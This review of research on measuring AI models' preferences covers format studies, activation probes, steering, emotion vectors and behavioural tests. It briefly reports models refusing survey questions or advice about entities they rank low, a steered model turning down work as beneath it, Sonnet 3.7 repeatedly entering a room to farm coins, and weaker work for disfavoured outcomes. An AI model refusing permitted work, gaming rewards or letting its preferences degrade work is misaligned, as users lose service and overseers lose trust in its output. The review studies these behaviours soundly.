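Studies that use different formats have reached different conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and found that preferences became more coherent in larger models, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues used thresholds and found few coherent preferences. But the studies also used different models and asked about different outcomes, so the format may not explain the disagreement.

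Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the format. The outcomes were 15 situations that might bear on a model's welfare, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, criticism, and engaging or repetitive work. Eight models answered in five formats:

- **Forced choice:** the model chooses between two described situations.
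- **Prediction:** the model predicts a choice it is about to make.
- **Numerical threshold:** the model plays the points game, with levels from 0 to 10.
- **Verbal threshold:** the model plays the same game, with levels described in words.
- **Exchange rate:** the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

Hung repeated everything five times, for a total of 11,400 scored answers. He converted each set into one score per outcome, with higher scores meaning that the model was more willing to accept it. He then averaged the scores over all eight models and compared the formats:

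| Formats compared | Correlation over the 15 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Forced choice and prediction | 0.99 |
| Numerical and verbal thresholds | 0.86 |
| Forced choice and numerical threshold | 0.01 |
| Forced choice and verbal threshold | −0.29 |

The 0.99 is unsurprising, since predicting a choice is nearly the same task as making it. The near-zero correlations are more of a problem for treating a tournament as a general measure of preference, because the outcomes the models accepted in forced choices barely predicted what they tolerated in the points game.

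With only 15 outcomes, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% range is about −0.51 to 0.52 for the numerical threshold and −0.70 to 0.26 for the verbal one. Forced choices and thresholds could therefore agree moderately, but probably not as well as the two thresholds agree with each other (95% range 0.62 to 0.95).

### What the 87.6% figure means

Hung's main result concerns how models differ from each other. If GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, accepts repetitive work more readily than other models in every format, for example, the difference seems to belong to the model. If it does so in forced choices but accepts such work less readily than others in the points game, the difference depends on the format.

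Hung split the differences between models into a part that changed with the format (87.6%) and a part that lasted across formats (12.4%). These differences account for only about a fifth of all the variation in the scores, so the 87.6% figure doesn't mean that 87.6% of a model's answer comes from the format. Much of the rest of the variation came from random differences between repeats (31.1%) and from effects of the format that all the models shared (29.7%).

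Noise can make formats appear to disagree when they don't. To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each imaginary model had one set of preferences and all five formats measured it. The share that seemed to depend on the format averaged 27.8%, was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations, and never exceeded 44.2%. Noise alone is therefore very unlikely to produce the observed 87.6%. That figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out each format and each model in turn, and then the four outcomes whose levels didn't describe intensity.

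The generalisability coefficient, calculated from the same analysis, estimates how much of the measured difference between the models would reappear if someone repeated the study with five new formats. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and here it was 0.348. With one format and one answer, it would be 0.051. Doubling the number of repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

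The 87.6% and the 0.348 both leave out preferences that all the models share. If every model prefers engaging work to deletion in every format, for example, that agreement doesn't help distinguish one model from another. But a tournament usually aims to rank items for a single model, so the shared order should count. Adding it to Hung's calculation, using his published variances, gives a coefficient of about 0.65 for five formats and 0.27 for one format with five repeats. A model's rankings of the outcomes in two randomly chosen formats would therefore have a correlation of about 0.27, which is better than the headline result suggests but still poor.

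### How far the result applies to tasks

The study's questions were about situations rather than the tasks that tournaments rank, and only two of its 15 outcomes, engaging work and repetitive work, are close to tasks. The coefficients for differences between models were 0.624 for engaging work and 0.460 for repetitive work. Both are above the overall 0.348, so formats may agree better about tasks than about deletion or memory. But each of these two coefficients is very uncertain because it is based on only five models and one outcome. The study also can't show how well 1-to-10 ratings agree with a tournament, because none of its five formats used such a rating.

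The main analysis needed a usable score in every cell, so Hung dropped three of the eight models:

- Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of its questions, and every exchange rate it gave was zero.
- Llama 3.1 70B returned too many answers that the software couldn't read.
- Hermes 3, which the company Nous Research built from Llama, often ran out of tokens before it finished.

Claude's absence matters most here, because the largest published series of task tournaments concerns Claude models. Hung kept Gemini 3.1 Pro in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rates were zero. He rescaled each model's scores in each format to the same spread, which would make Gemini's few nonzero rates look like a full set of preferences. The rescaling can't explain the whole result, because the figure stayed above 80% whichever format he removed.

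The verbal threshold may also contain a scoring error. A model that keeps taking the points is accepting the consequence if it is bad but turning it down if it is good, such as free time, so the scores for good outcomes have to run in the opposite direction. Hung had to write the wording for good outcomes himself, because the original study of pain had none that fitted, and he acknowledges that a mistake there could have produced the negative correlations. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because the verbal threshold agrees well with the numerical one, but the scores for good outcomes alone could be reversed by mistake. Correcting them would not change the 0.01 for the numerical threshold.

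Hung wrote the paper alone for a short research sprint and collected all the answers in under two hours on one day. He kept every raw response, so others can check the scoring. Until someone repeats the study with tasks, it gives good reason to doubt that formats are interchangeable but is weak evidence for any exact figure.

### Different preferences or bad measurements

The formats might disagree because they measure different things. A forced choice shows which of two outcomes is judged better, a threshold shows when a drawback outweighs an instruction to collect points, and an exchange rate compares quantities. A person's answers on such measures can differ without being inconsistent. Someone may prefer opera to cinema and still refuse to pay more for an opera ticket, because they go to the cinema every week and have little money left. On this view, a tournament ranking is sound but only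 covers choices between tasks.

Alternatively, the formats may all measure the same preference, but some may do so badly. Constant zeros, misread words and mislabelled scales all support this view. If those faults explain the disagreement, better prompts should bring the formats' results closer together, and the ranking could then support broader claims.

Both explanations probably contribute, and four tests could separate them:

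1. Run each format twice with different paraphrases. Two formats can't agree with each other if one of them doesn't agree with itself.
2. Include tasks with an obvious order, such as alphabetising 20, 200 and 2,000 words. A format that can't recover this order is measuring badly.
3. Change one feature at a time. If removing the instruction to maximise points brings the thresholds close to the forced choices, obedience was the source of the difference.
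4. Check what each format predicts. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that stated preferences correlate with behaviour, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

The first test allows a correction for noise, which divides the correlation between two formats by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose a tournament and a threshold correlate at 0.2. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.22, so they measure different things. If the tournament's reliability is 0.9 but the threshold's is 0.1, the corrected correlation is 0.67, and the threshold is mostly noise.

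The agreement of 0.86 between the two thresholds suggests they aren't just noise. But both are measured with the same points game, so they could agree because models respond to the game consistently, whatever outcome is at stake.

### Which format to use

| Question | Format | Check to include |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks does the model choose over others? | Tournament | Both orders of each pair |
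| Does the model like a task at all? | Ratings, and a tournament with an opt-out option | Some tasks that ought to get low ratings |
| How much tedious work will it accept? | Threshold, with real work as the cost | A version with no cost, and an option that is worse in every way |
| How much of one task is worth another? | Exchange rate | The same question in reverse |
| Has a new version's order of preference changed? | Tournament, identical for both versions | A second run of the old version |

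A tournament is the best starting point for ranking tasks, because it separates tasks that get the same rating and doesn't require the model to use a scale consistently. Ratings are easy to add, since rating 40 tasks ten times each takes only 400 queries. They are most useful when they contradict the tournament. If a model chooses a task in every comparison but rates it 2, it may dislike all the tasks in the pool and this one the least, or it may be using the scale in an unexpected way.

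Thresholds take more work to design and need a trial run to find a range in which the model switches. Directly asked exchange rates seem the least reliable of the four. In Hung's study, only 71.9% of the exchange-rate answers were usable, compared with 92.3% for the verbal threshold. Exchange rates are worth asking for only when the question is about the rate itself, and a range of rates from several wordings is safer to publish than a single number.

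## Comparing the ranking with measures taken from model activations

Tournaments, ratings and thresholds all depend on what a model writes, and Hung found that different formats can give very different results for the same model. Anyone with a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes before it writes anything.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, with 5,376 activations per token at each layer. Researchers treat each list as a vector in a 5,376-dimensional space and look for directions that correspond to a property of the text. A task's position along such a direction serves as its score for that property.

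### Projection and cosine similarity

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the direction of interest was (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The projection of a task's vector onto this direction is

0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

and measures how far the vector extends along it. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the vector's own length, √(x₁² + x₂²). It runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (the opposite direction).

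| Task | Activations | Length | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a script | (6, 2) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Write a poem | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Alphabetise a list | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage a car | (1, −3) | 3.2 | −1.0 | −0.32 |

Debugging has the highest projection because its vector is longer, although the poem's vector lines up slightly better with the direction. Researchers mostly use projection to score tasks and cosine similarity to compare directions. In 5,376 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

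### Linear probes and emotion vectors

A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to scores they already have. For a task ranking, it has the form

predicted score = w · x + b

where x is the task's activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so w is the direction. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that best reproduce the tournament scores, which means that some agreement between probe and ranking is built in. With more weights than tasks, a linear function can match any list of scores, even random ones. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights, but only predictions for new tasks show whether the probe has found anything.

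Anthropic computes an emotion vector from a model's activations on synthetic stories whose characters experience a particular emotion, such as feeling inspired. The computation uses no task scores from the tournament, so if highly ranked tasks also have high projections onto the "inspired" vector, the agreement is independent evidence about the ranking. But it is evidence about an emotion concept, and a model could choose tasks for reasons unrelated to emotion.

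### Predicting Gemma's choices

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, describes a probe for Gemma-3-27B's task preferences. The researcher's procedure was as follows:

1. Take 10,000 tasks from five collections, which cover real user queries, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another.
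2. Show the model two tasks at a time and have it choose one and complete it. An adaptive schedule gave each task about 15 comparisons.
3. Fit a Thurstonian model to get a utility for every task.
4. Show the model each task on its own and record the activations at layer 31, at the marker that opens the model's turn.
5. Fit a ridge probe that predicts the utilities from the activations.
6. Run a second tournament on 4,000 new tasks. Use half of them to set the ridge penalty and the other half to test the probe.

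Three repeats of the tournament gave utilities that correlated with the original ones at 0.94. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with their utilities at 0.86. In 77% of cases, the probe correctly predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. The highest achievable accuracy on this test is about 87%, because even the fitted utilities don't reproduce all the model's choices.

With a correlation of 0.86, the probe's typical error is about half the standard deviation of the utilities, which is small enough to sort tasks into broad tiers but too large to order tasks with similar utilities. The probe takes little compute to use, since it scores a new task from one pass through the model, with no comparisons.

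A reader suggested in the comments that the probe might detect only which option the model was about to mention. Step 4 rules out the simple form of this explanation, because the model sees only one task and has no options to choose between.

The method also works on other models. The same researcher's probe for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 0.915 but did poorly on safety-related topics. The model refused about 35% of harmful requests, which probably made the utilities of those requests unreliable. Gilg and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the post, reached 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen-3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

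### Detecting a preference or a topic

A probe can predict a ranking without detecting anything like a preference. Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that detected only these topics would predict much of the ranking.

The MATS researcher therefore fitted the probe to 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the twelfth. The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82. Gilg and colleagues got correlations of 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen in a similar test with 14 topics.

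The researcher also fitted probes to activations from the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. These probes predicted the assistant's utilities at 0.63, with a much larger drop on unseen topics. Probes fitted to the output of a small text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector representing its meaning, reached only 0.35 on unseen topics. This suggested that the content of a task explains little of the ranking.

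A commenter objected that this encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too small for a fair comparison. The researcher then tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is several hundred times larger, and it did almost as well as the base model. So the content of a task explains much more than the figure of 0.35 indicated. Gilg and colleagues also used the larger encoder, and their probes for both models outperformed it, by a wider margin on unseen topics.

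That remaining advantage might come from the model's preferences, or from a better summary of the task in its activations. Training a model as an assistant may teach it to collect information about the request at the marker where its own turn begins, which would help any probe that reads activations there. The researcher noted in the comments that an advantage over the base model wouldn't rule this out. The commenter agreed and proposed fitting probes to model A's activations to predict model B's choices, and the reverse. If each model's choices were easiest to predict from its own activations, a better summary would be a less likely explanation. The test would require two models with quite different preferences.

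Harmful requests could also inflate the result, as they do for other correlations with a ranking. Gilg and colleagues refitted everything five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time. The probe's direction barely changed without the main collection of harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.96). It changed more without a collection of ordinary instructions (0.71). The direction therefore doesn't depend mainly on the harmful requests, although the correlation might still be lower without them.

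### Changing the preference but not the task

If a probe only detects topics, its score for a task should stay about the same when the model's preference changes. The MATS researcher tested this by giving the model instructions, such as "You hate cheese", about eight subjects that the probe had not been fitted to. For tasks on those subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.65.

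In a harder test, the researcher reran the tournament under each instruction. The new utilities had a correlation of 0.11 with the original ones, so the instructions had changed the ranking almost completely. The original probe, applied to activations recorded under the new instructions, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.63 with the new utilities and got 66% of pairs right. If it had reproduced the old ranking, its correlation would have been close to 0.11.

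Other tests put two preferences in conflict, for instance by giving a mathematics problem about cheese to a model that "hates" cheese. The correlation between changes in the probe's score and changes in choice was still 0.86 to 0.88. In the most precise test, the model read two ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which expressed either an interest or a dislike. The task matching that interest ranked first out of 50 by the probe's measure in 36 of 40 comparisons, and second in the other four.

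These results show that the probe responds to more than the task. But the new preference is written in the prompt, where a text encoder can detect it too. Gilg and colleagues found that an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so a reversal alone doesn't show that a probe measures the model's own preference.

The evil character gave a clearer contrast between the probe and the text encoder. The team paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites, gave Gemma a reply that carried out each one, and read the probe at the end of the reply. Harmful items scored 4.52 points below harmless ones with no character prompt, but 1.15 points above them under the evil character. With the text encoder, the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01 but did not reverse. This is good evidence that the probe detects something the encoder misses, but the reversal appeared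 in only one model and at one reading position. In Qwen, and in Gemma when the team read the probe at the end of the request, the gap only narrowed.

The probe may also measure something broader than how much the model likes a task. The same direction separates true statements from false ones, with Gemma's average scores for the two groups 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, comparing them would identify the true statement in about 91% of random true-false pairs. Perhaps the direction represents how well something suits the character the model is playing, which would include both telling the truth and doing welcome work.

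### From one character to another

The MATS researcher also tested whether the assistant's probe could predict the choices of characters with their own tastes:

| Character | Correlation between the assistant's probe and the character's utilities |
|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Obsessive lover of beauty | 0.73 |
| Ruthless villain | 0.38 |
| Sadist | −0.16 |

The sadist reversed the usual order and preferred harmful requests by a wide margin. The negative correlation means the probe failed on this character, as it would if it measured only the assistant's preferences. A probe fitted to the villain predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.68, so the activations contained information about the sadist's preferences.

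Gilg and colleagues later found a positive correlation of 0.243 between the probe's predictions and the evil character's utilities, even though those utilities are slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's. This time they read a different token at the next layer and fitted the probe to fewer tasks, and it isn't clear which change mattered. The positive correlation supports the idea that the two characters share some representation of preference. But the probe explains only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities, so it would be nearly useless for ranking that character's tasks.

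For every pair of the seven characters, a probe trained on one character predicted the other's utilities better than the first character's own utilities did. Training on more characters also improved prediction. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for a new character rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four. An earlier abstract described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the current paper claims only that some information transfers.

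The more cautious claim fits the results of training a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. A new version of a model also has new weights, so the experimenter should fit a new probe to it, or at least check the old one against new comparisons.

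### Steering the model's choices

A probe can predict a model's choices without detecting anything that influences them. To test for influence, researchers can steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

The MATS researcher added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The test used 300 pairs in which Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time. Steering by 3% of the typical length of an activation vector changed how often Gemma chose a task by about 17 percentage points. A random direction had almost no effect (−0.8 points). Some of the 300 pairs may have looked balanced only because the model always chose whichever task came first, and those choices would have been harder to change by steering.

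Gilg and colleagues got a much stronger effect by steering at layer 23, where the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99% as steering went from −6% to +6%. They found that the direction predicts preferences best around layer 32 but affects choices most around layer 23, which probably explains the weaker result in the original post. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, partly because stronger steering makes the text incoherent. This makes the exact endpoints less reliable, but it can't account for an effect this large.

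The same method moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 points in a test on ten pairs, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Much stronger steering didn't help, so a direction can evidently predict choices very well and still give little control over them.

Even Gemma can choose without this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, while removing random directions changed more. Their explanation is that the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions. A task's projection onto this direction is therefore one useful indicator of preference, but other directions could carry much of the same information.

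Another experiment found that the model's activations just before it answers partly encode a position. The team ran the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. The model's choice switched about 84% of the time. It still switched about 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, as though the copied activations encoded "the second task" regardless of what that task was. Probes fitted to tasks shown one at a time avoid this problem.

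The MATS researcher also tried steering the model's ratings, using 200 tasks and three answer formats. Steering on the task's tokens had changed the model's choices, but it did not noticeably change the ratings. Steering at the start of the model's turn raised the ratings in two of the three formats, from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". A direction fitted to choices can therefore change ratings, which suggests the two measures have something in common.

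The direction might also just make Gemma more positive about everything. Gilg and colleagues found that strong positive steering led it to rate its willingness at 12 out of 10 and to turn down some work as beneath it. Asking a steered model to rate something it has no stake in, such as the quality of a stranger's essay, would help show how general the effect is.

### Emotion vectors and task rankings

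In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared emotion vectors with the Elo ratings from its 3,600-task tournament. It gave each model one task at a time, recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, and calculated how strongly each emotion vector was present in them. It then correlated those values with the ratings.

| Model | Highest correlations with Elo | Lowest correlations with Elo |
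|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | surprised 0.42, ecstatic 0.39, exasperated 0.39 | indifferent −0.61, resigned −0.54, sluggish −0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ecstatic 0.62, surprised 0.58, alarmed 0.49 | compassionate −0.57, skeptical −0.53, self-conscious −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | surprised 0.44, enraged 0.44, inspired 0.39 | self-conscious −0.61, docile −0.52, skeptical −0.37 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | awestruck 0.50, amazed 0.49, infatuated 0.47 | indifferent −0.61, resigned −0.54, docile −0.54 |

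Chance can't explain correlations this large. With 3,600 tasks, even the best of a few hundred unrelated vectors would seldom have a correlation above about 0.05 with the ratings.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to intense. Ecstasy and rage are both high in arousal, but only ecstasy is pleasant. When Anthropic projected the emotion readings onto these two axes, the correlation between arousal and Elo was between 0.35 and 0.43 in all four models. The correlation between valence and Elo ranged from −0.14 to 0.22.

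Valence explained at most about 5% of the variation in Elo ratings, and in at least one model the correlation was negative. If a high rank meant that a task gave the model something like pleasure, the correlation should be clearly positive in every model. Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement on the tasks they prefer, but not necessarily positive feeling, and suggests that many of these tasks involve a hard problem or a person in difficulty. The card's overview of methods lists valence among the emotion concepts that correlate with preferences, but the detailed results don't consistently support this.

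The lack of a clear link with valence doesn't show that the model dislikes its favourite tasks either. The emotion vectors respond to any character's emotions, including the user's. Mythos Preview's favourite tasks include a request from a pet owner frightened by a dog's blood results, and the owner's fear could lower the valence reading whatever the model's attitude to the task. The ranking by helpfulness supports this explanation somewhat. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose the most helpful task, the emotion that correlated most with the ranking was "desperate", at 0.48, probably because the people asking for help were desperate.

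Refusals could explain part of the link with arousal. The token before the reply reflects the emotional tone of what the model is about to write. Harmful requests rank last, and the model may be about to refuse them in a calm, flat tone. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are harmful, with ratings 400 points below the rest and arousal two standard deviations lower. Even if ratings within each group were unrelated to arousal and had a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation across all tasks would be about 0.40. The card doesn't report correlations for harmless tasks alone, which would settle the question.

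Anthropic also found a direction in Mythos Preview's activations that responds to intellectual tasks with many parts. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, each active on only a few kinds of text. Projection onto this direction correlated with Elo at 0.47, and the emotion vectors most similar to it were "stimulated" and "inspired". These results fit the idea that the model favours engaging work, but they are weaker evidence than the emotion correlations because Anthropic found the direction by analysing tasks it already knew the model liked.

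Researchers outside Anthropic have found emotion representations in several other model families and used related directions to change the emotional content of generated text (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*). Such results make emotion vectors credible as measures of emotion concepts. Anthropic doesn't treat its readings of these vectors as evidence for or against subjective experience.

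### Putting choices, ratings and activations together

No study found so far uses a tournament, a rating scale and an activation measure on the same tasks, which would be more informative than using any two of them. The MATS post comes closest. It measured the model's choices, fitted a probe to them and used the probe to steer the model's ratings, but it doesn't report how well the model's unsteered ratings agreed with its choices.

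*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers part of the comparison. It had models rate their motivation for tasks and, in separate sessions, choose between two tasks and carry one out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average, so the ratings agreed with the choices at least in direction.

*Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of states such as wellbeing and interest with probes for the same concepts. If a wellbeing rating reports a distinct internal state, it should be more closely related to the wellbeing probe than to probes for other concepts. The wellbeing probe's advantage over the strongest other probe was only 0.07 standard deviations, and the interest probe had no advantage. Neither result was statistically significant. A correlation between a rating and the probe for the same concept is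 therefore weak evidence that the rating measures that concept.

Someone with an open-weight model could run the full comparison on 300 harmless tasks:

1. Compare each task with 50 others, which takes 7,500 queries.
2. Have the model rate each task ten times in fresh conversations, for another 3,000.
3. Record the activations for each task alone, and calculate valence and arousal from emotion vectors.
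4. Fit one probe to the choices and another to the ratings, using half the tasks, and test each on both measures in the other half.
5. Repeat the tournament and the ratings to estimate how much of any disagreement is noise.

If the probe for choices predicted ratings about as well as the probe for ratings did, the two formats would probably measure much the same thing. Predictions are a better test of this than the cosine similarity between the two probes. Gilg and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 between probes for different characters, yet each probe predicted the other characters' utilities at about 0.44 on average.

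### Closed models

All of these methods require access to the model's internal computations. Companies that sell closed models normally provide only the text of a reply, and sometimes a few token probabilities. Outside researchers can fit probes to Gemma, Qwen or GPT-OSS, but they can't check Anthropic's correlations for Mythos Preview unless Anthropic gives them access or publishes the activations.

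An outsider can still fit a text encoder to a closed model's tournament scores and predict its choices on new tasks. This would show how much of the ranking follows from the content of the tasks, but it wouldn't measure what the closed model computes internally. Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones either, since steering almost completely controlled Gemma's choices but barely changed Qwen's.

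## Checking the ranking against what models do

A tournament may put inventing a language near the top and alphabetising a list near the bottom. If that order reflects something that guides the model more generally, it should predict what the model does outside the choice prompt. The model might work harder at inventing the language, keep at it longer, avoid alphabetising the list, or give something up to do the first task instead of the second. Most of the evidence so far comes from rankings of outcomes, organisations, topics or values, so it bears on task rankings only indirectly.

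### Choosing a task and then doing it

Picking a label has no consequences for a model, so having it also do the task it picks is a stronger test. The test shows that the choice determines which task the model does, but it doesn't show that the model would accept a burden to get the task it prefers, because nobody knows whether writing a long or dull reply is a burden to a model.

Researchers can also look at how well the model does each task. *Motivation in Large Language Models* had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100 and, separately, do it. Another model judged the results. The ratings correlated at 0.33 with judged performance and at 0.18 with the length of the reply.

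These correlations compare different tasks, which weakens them as evidence of effort. One of the repetitive tasks was to count from one to a billion. No model can finish that in a reply, so its response would score badly however motivated it was. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the consequences of the result.

### Offering a model the outcomes it ranks highly

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, runs that test on seven models, among them DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Cost kept the researchers from including the latest frontier models. The procedure was as follows:

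1. Have each model choose between outcomes, and fit a Thurstonian ranking. The outcomes were of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies.
2. Write two prompts for the same piece of writing. Both describe a competition in which a sponsor will fund some outcome if the entry wins. One names an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other names one from the bottom third.
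3. Have the model write an entry for each prompt.
4. Have three other models compare the two entries in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and take the majority verdict.

The entries were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The models' choices were consistent enough that the fitted rankings predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices in all 28 combinations of model and outcome type.

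The researchers collected 8,400 judged pairs and ran several other contrasts with the same kinds of writing:

| First entry | Second entry | First entry wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Prompt urges maximum effort | No such urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
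| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% range for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, and no model did reliably better on any kind of writing when a high-ranked outcome was at stake. The judges declared a tie in about 54% of these pairs. If each tie counts as half a win, the high-ranked outcome was ahead by only about one percentage point. The experiment rules out a large effect but not one that small.

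The third row shows that the models could write better essays and that the judges could tell when they did. The result did not change when the models were allowed to reason before writing, or when the gap between the two outcomes was wider.

However, most of the low-ranked outcomes were still good. Saving one cockroach ranks below saving 60 people, but a model has no reason to write a worse essay to stop the cockroach from being saved. Only the policies included many outcomes that the models might oppose, such as a total ban on abortion. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by the gap between the outcomes. In the group with the widest gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. *do llms have desires*, a post about the study by one of the researchers, attributes that result to the policies and suggests that the models did worse work for policies they ranked low. One group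 out of ten is weak evidence, but it fits the last row of the table, where harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the writing.

### Whether effort is the right test

The post argues that desires motivate behaviour by definition, so a preference that never affects effort isn't a desire. A ranking in the thin sense records which option the model picks, and that preference need not affect its effort. For example, a translator who would rather see a fee go to one charity than another may translate equally well for both.

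Training could also explain the null result. Developers train models to do good work whatever its purpose, so the models' preferences may have little effect on the quality of their work. Urging the models to try their hardest didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The researchers chose the four kinds of writing because urging did improve them, so a simple ceiling on quality can't explain the null result.

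But an instruction to try harder is different from a reward, because a model can obey it without caring about anything. The experiment includes no reward that is known to work, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* suggests that one may be hard to find. Telling a model that a task would earn it $1,000 made it more likely to choose that task, but prompts meant to motivate did not reliably improve the work. Telling it that a task was meaningless reliably made the work worse. If positive incentives seldom improve the work, the failure of high-ranked outcomes to improve it is weaker evidence against the ranking than it first seems. An experimenter might learn more by testing outcomes that the model opposes.

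### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked at several kinds of behaviour in the same models. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to by asking five unnamed frontier models about all 2,556 pairs. It then tested whether the ranking predicted what each model did in separate conversations:

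| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for low-ranked entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear link in two |
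| Longer tasks using software tools | No significant effect |

The first result partly follows from the test's design, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. It still matters to users, who get advice that follows the model's ranking without having asked what the model prefers.

The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to base them on preference. But the low-ranked entities might be the more controversial ones, and a model trained to avoid controversy could both rank them low and refuse to discuss them.

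On reading questions, the effect was tiny or absent. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. The tests on longer tasks used only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may outweigh the preference when a task involves helping a user. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect only associations learned from text, which are enough to produce consistent answers but not to drive behaviour.

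### Letting a model choose where to go

Tagliabue and Dung gave models more freedom and put prices on some of the options. They first asked each of three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about. They then built a text environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour of the four rooms, the model could move around, read letters or wait, and it answered every letter it read.

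Each model had ten sessions in each of three versions. In the first, movement was free. In the second, the model had 200 coins to spend. After four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2, and the other two rooms 10 each. In the third, also after four letters, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20.

| Model | Free movement | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
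|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

The figures are the average share of letters that came from the favourite room, and an even spread would give 25%. With free movement, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 went where their earlier answers suggested they would, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. When rooms paid coins, Sonnet 3.7 mostly walked in and out of the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 in ten minutes.

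The favourite room's 25% share seems to be weaker evidence of a strong preference than Tagliabue and Dung suggest. They argue that a tenfold difference in price should have pushed the share close to zero. But coins could only be spent on entering rooms, and one payment gave access to every letter in the room. Of the 28 sessions with costs and a recorded final balance, 26 ended with at least 128 of the 200 coins unspent, so the models could easily afford their favourite room. The first four letters also came before any prices applied. Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters per session in the version with rewards, so much of its 25% may date from before the rewards began.

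Free movement gives the clearest evidence, but it tests only whether the models favoured topics they had named over everything else. The researchers never asked the models to rank coding, repetitive work and criticism. Opus 4 read about two letters per session from each of the rooms for those three topics, so it showed no sign of avoiding criticism.

The verbal reports used in the comparison can also shift when only the requested answer format changes. In a second experiment, Opus 4's average score on a wellbeing questionnaire, which runs from 42 to 294, rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt asked it to put its answers in a code block.

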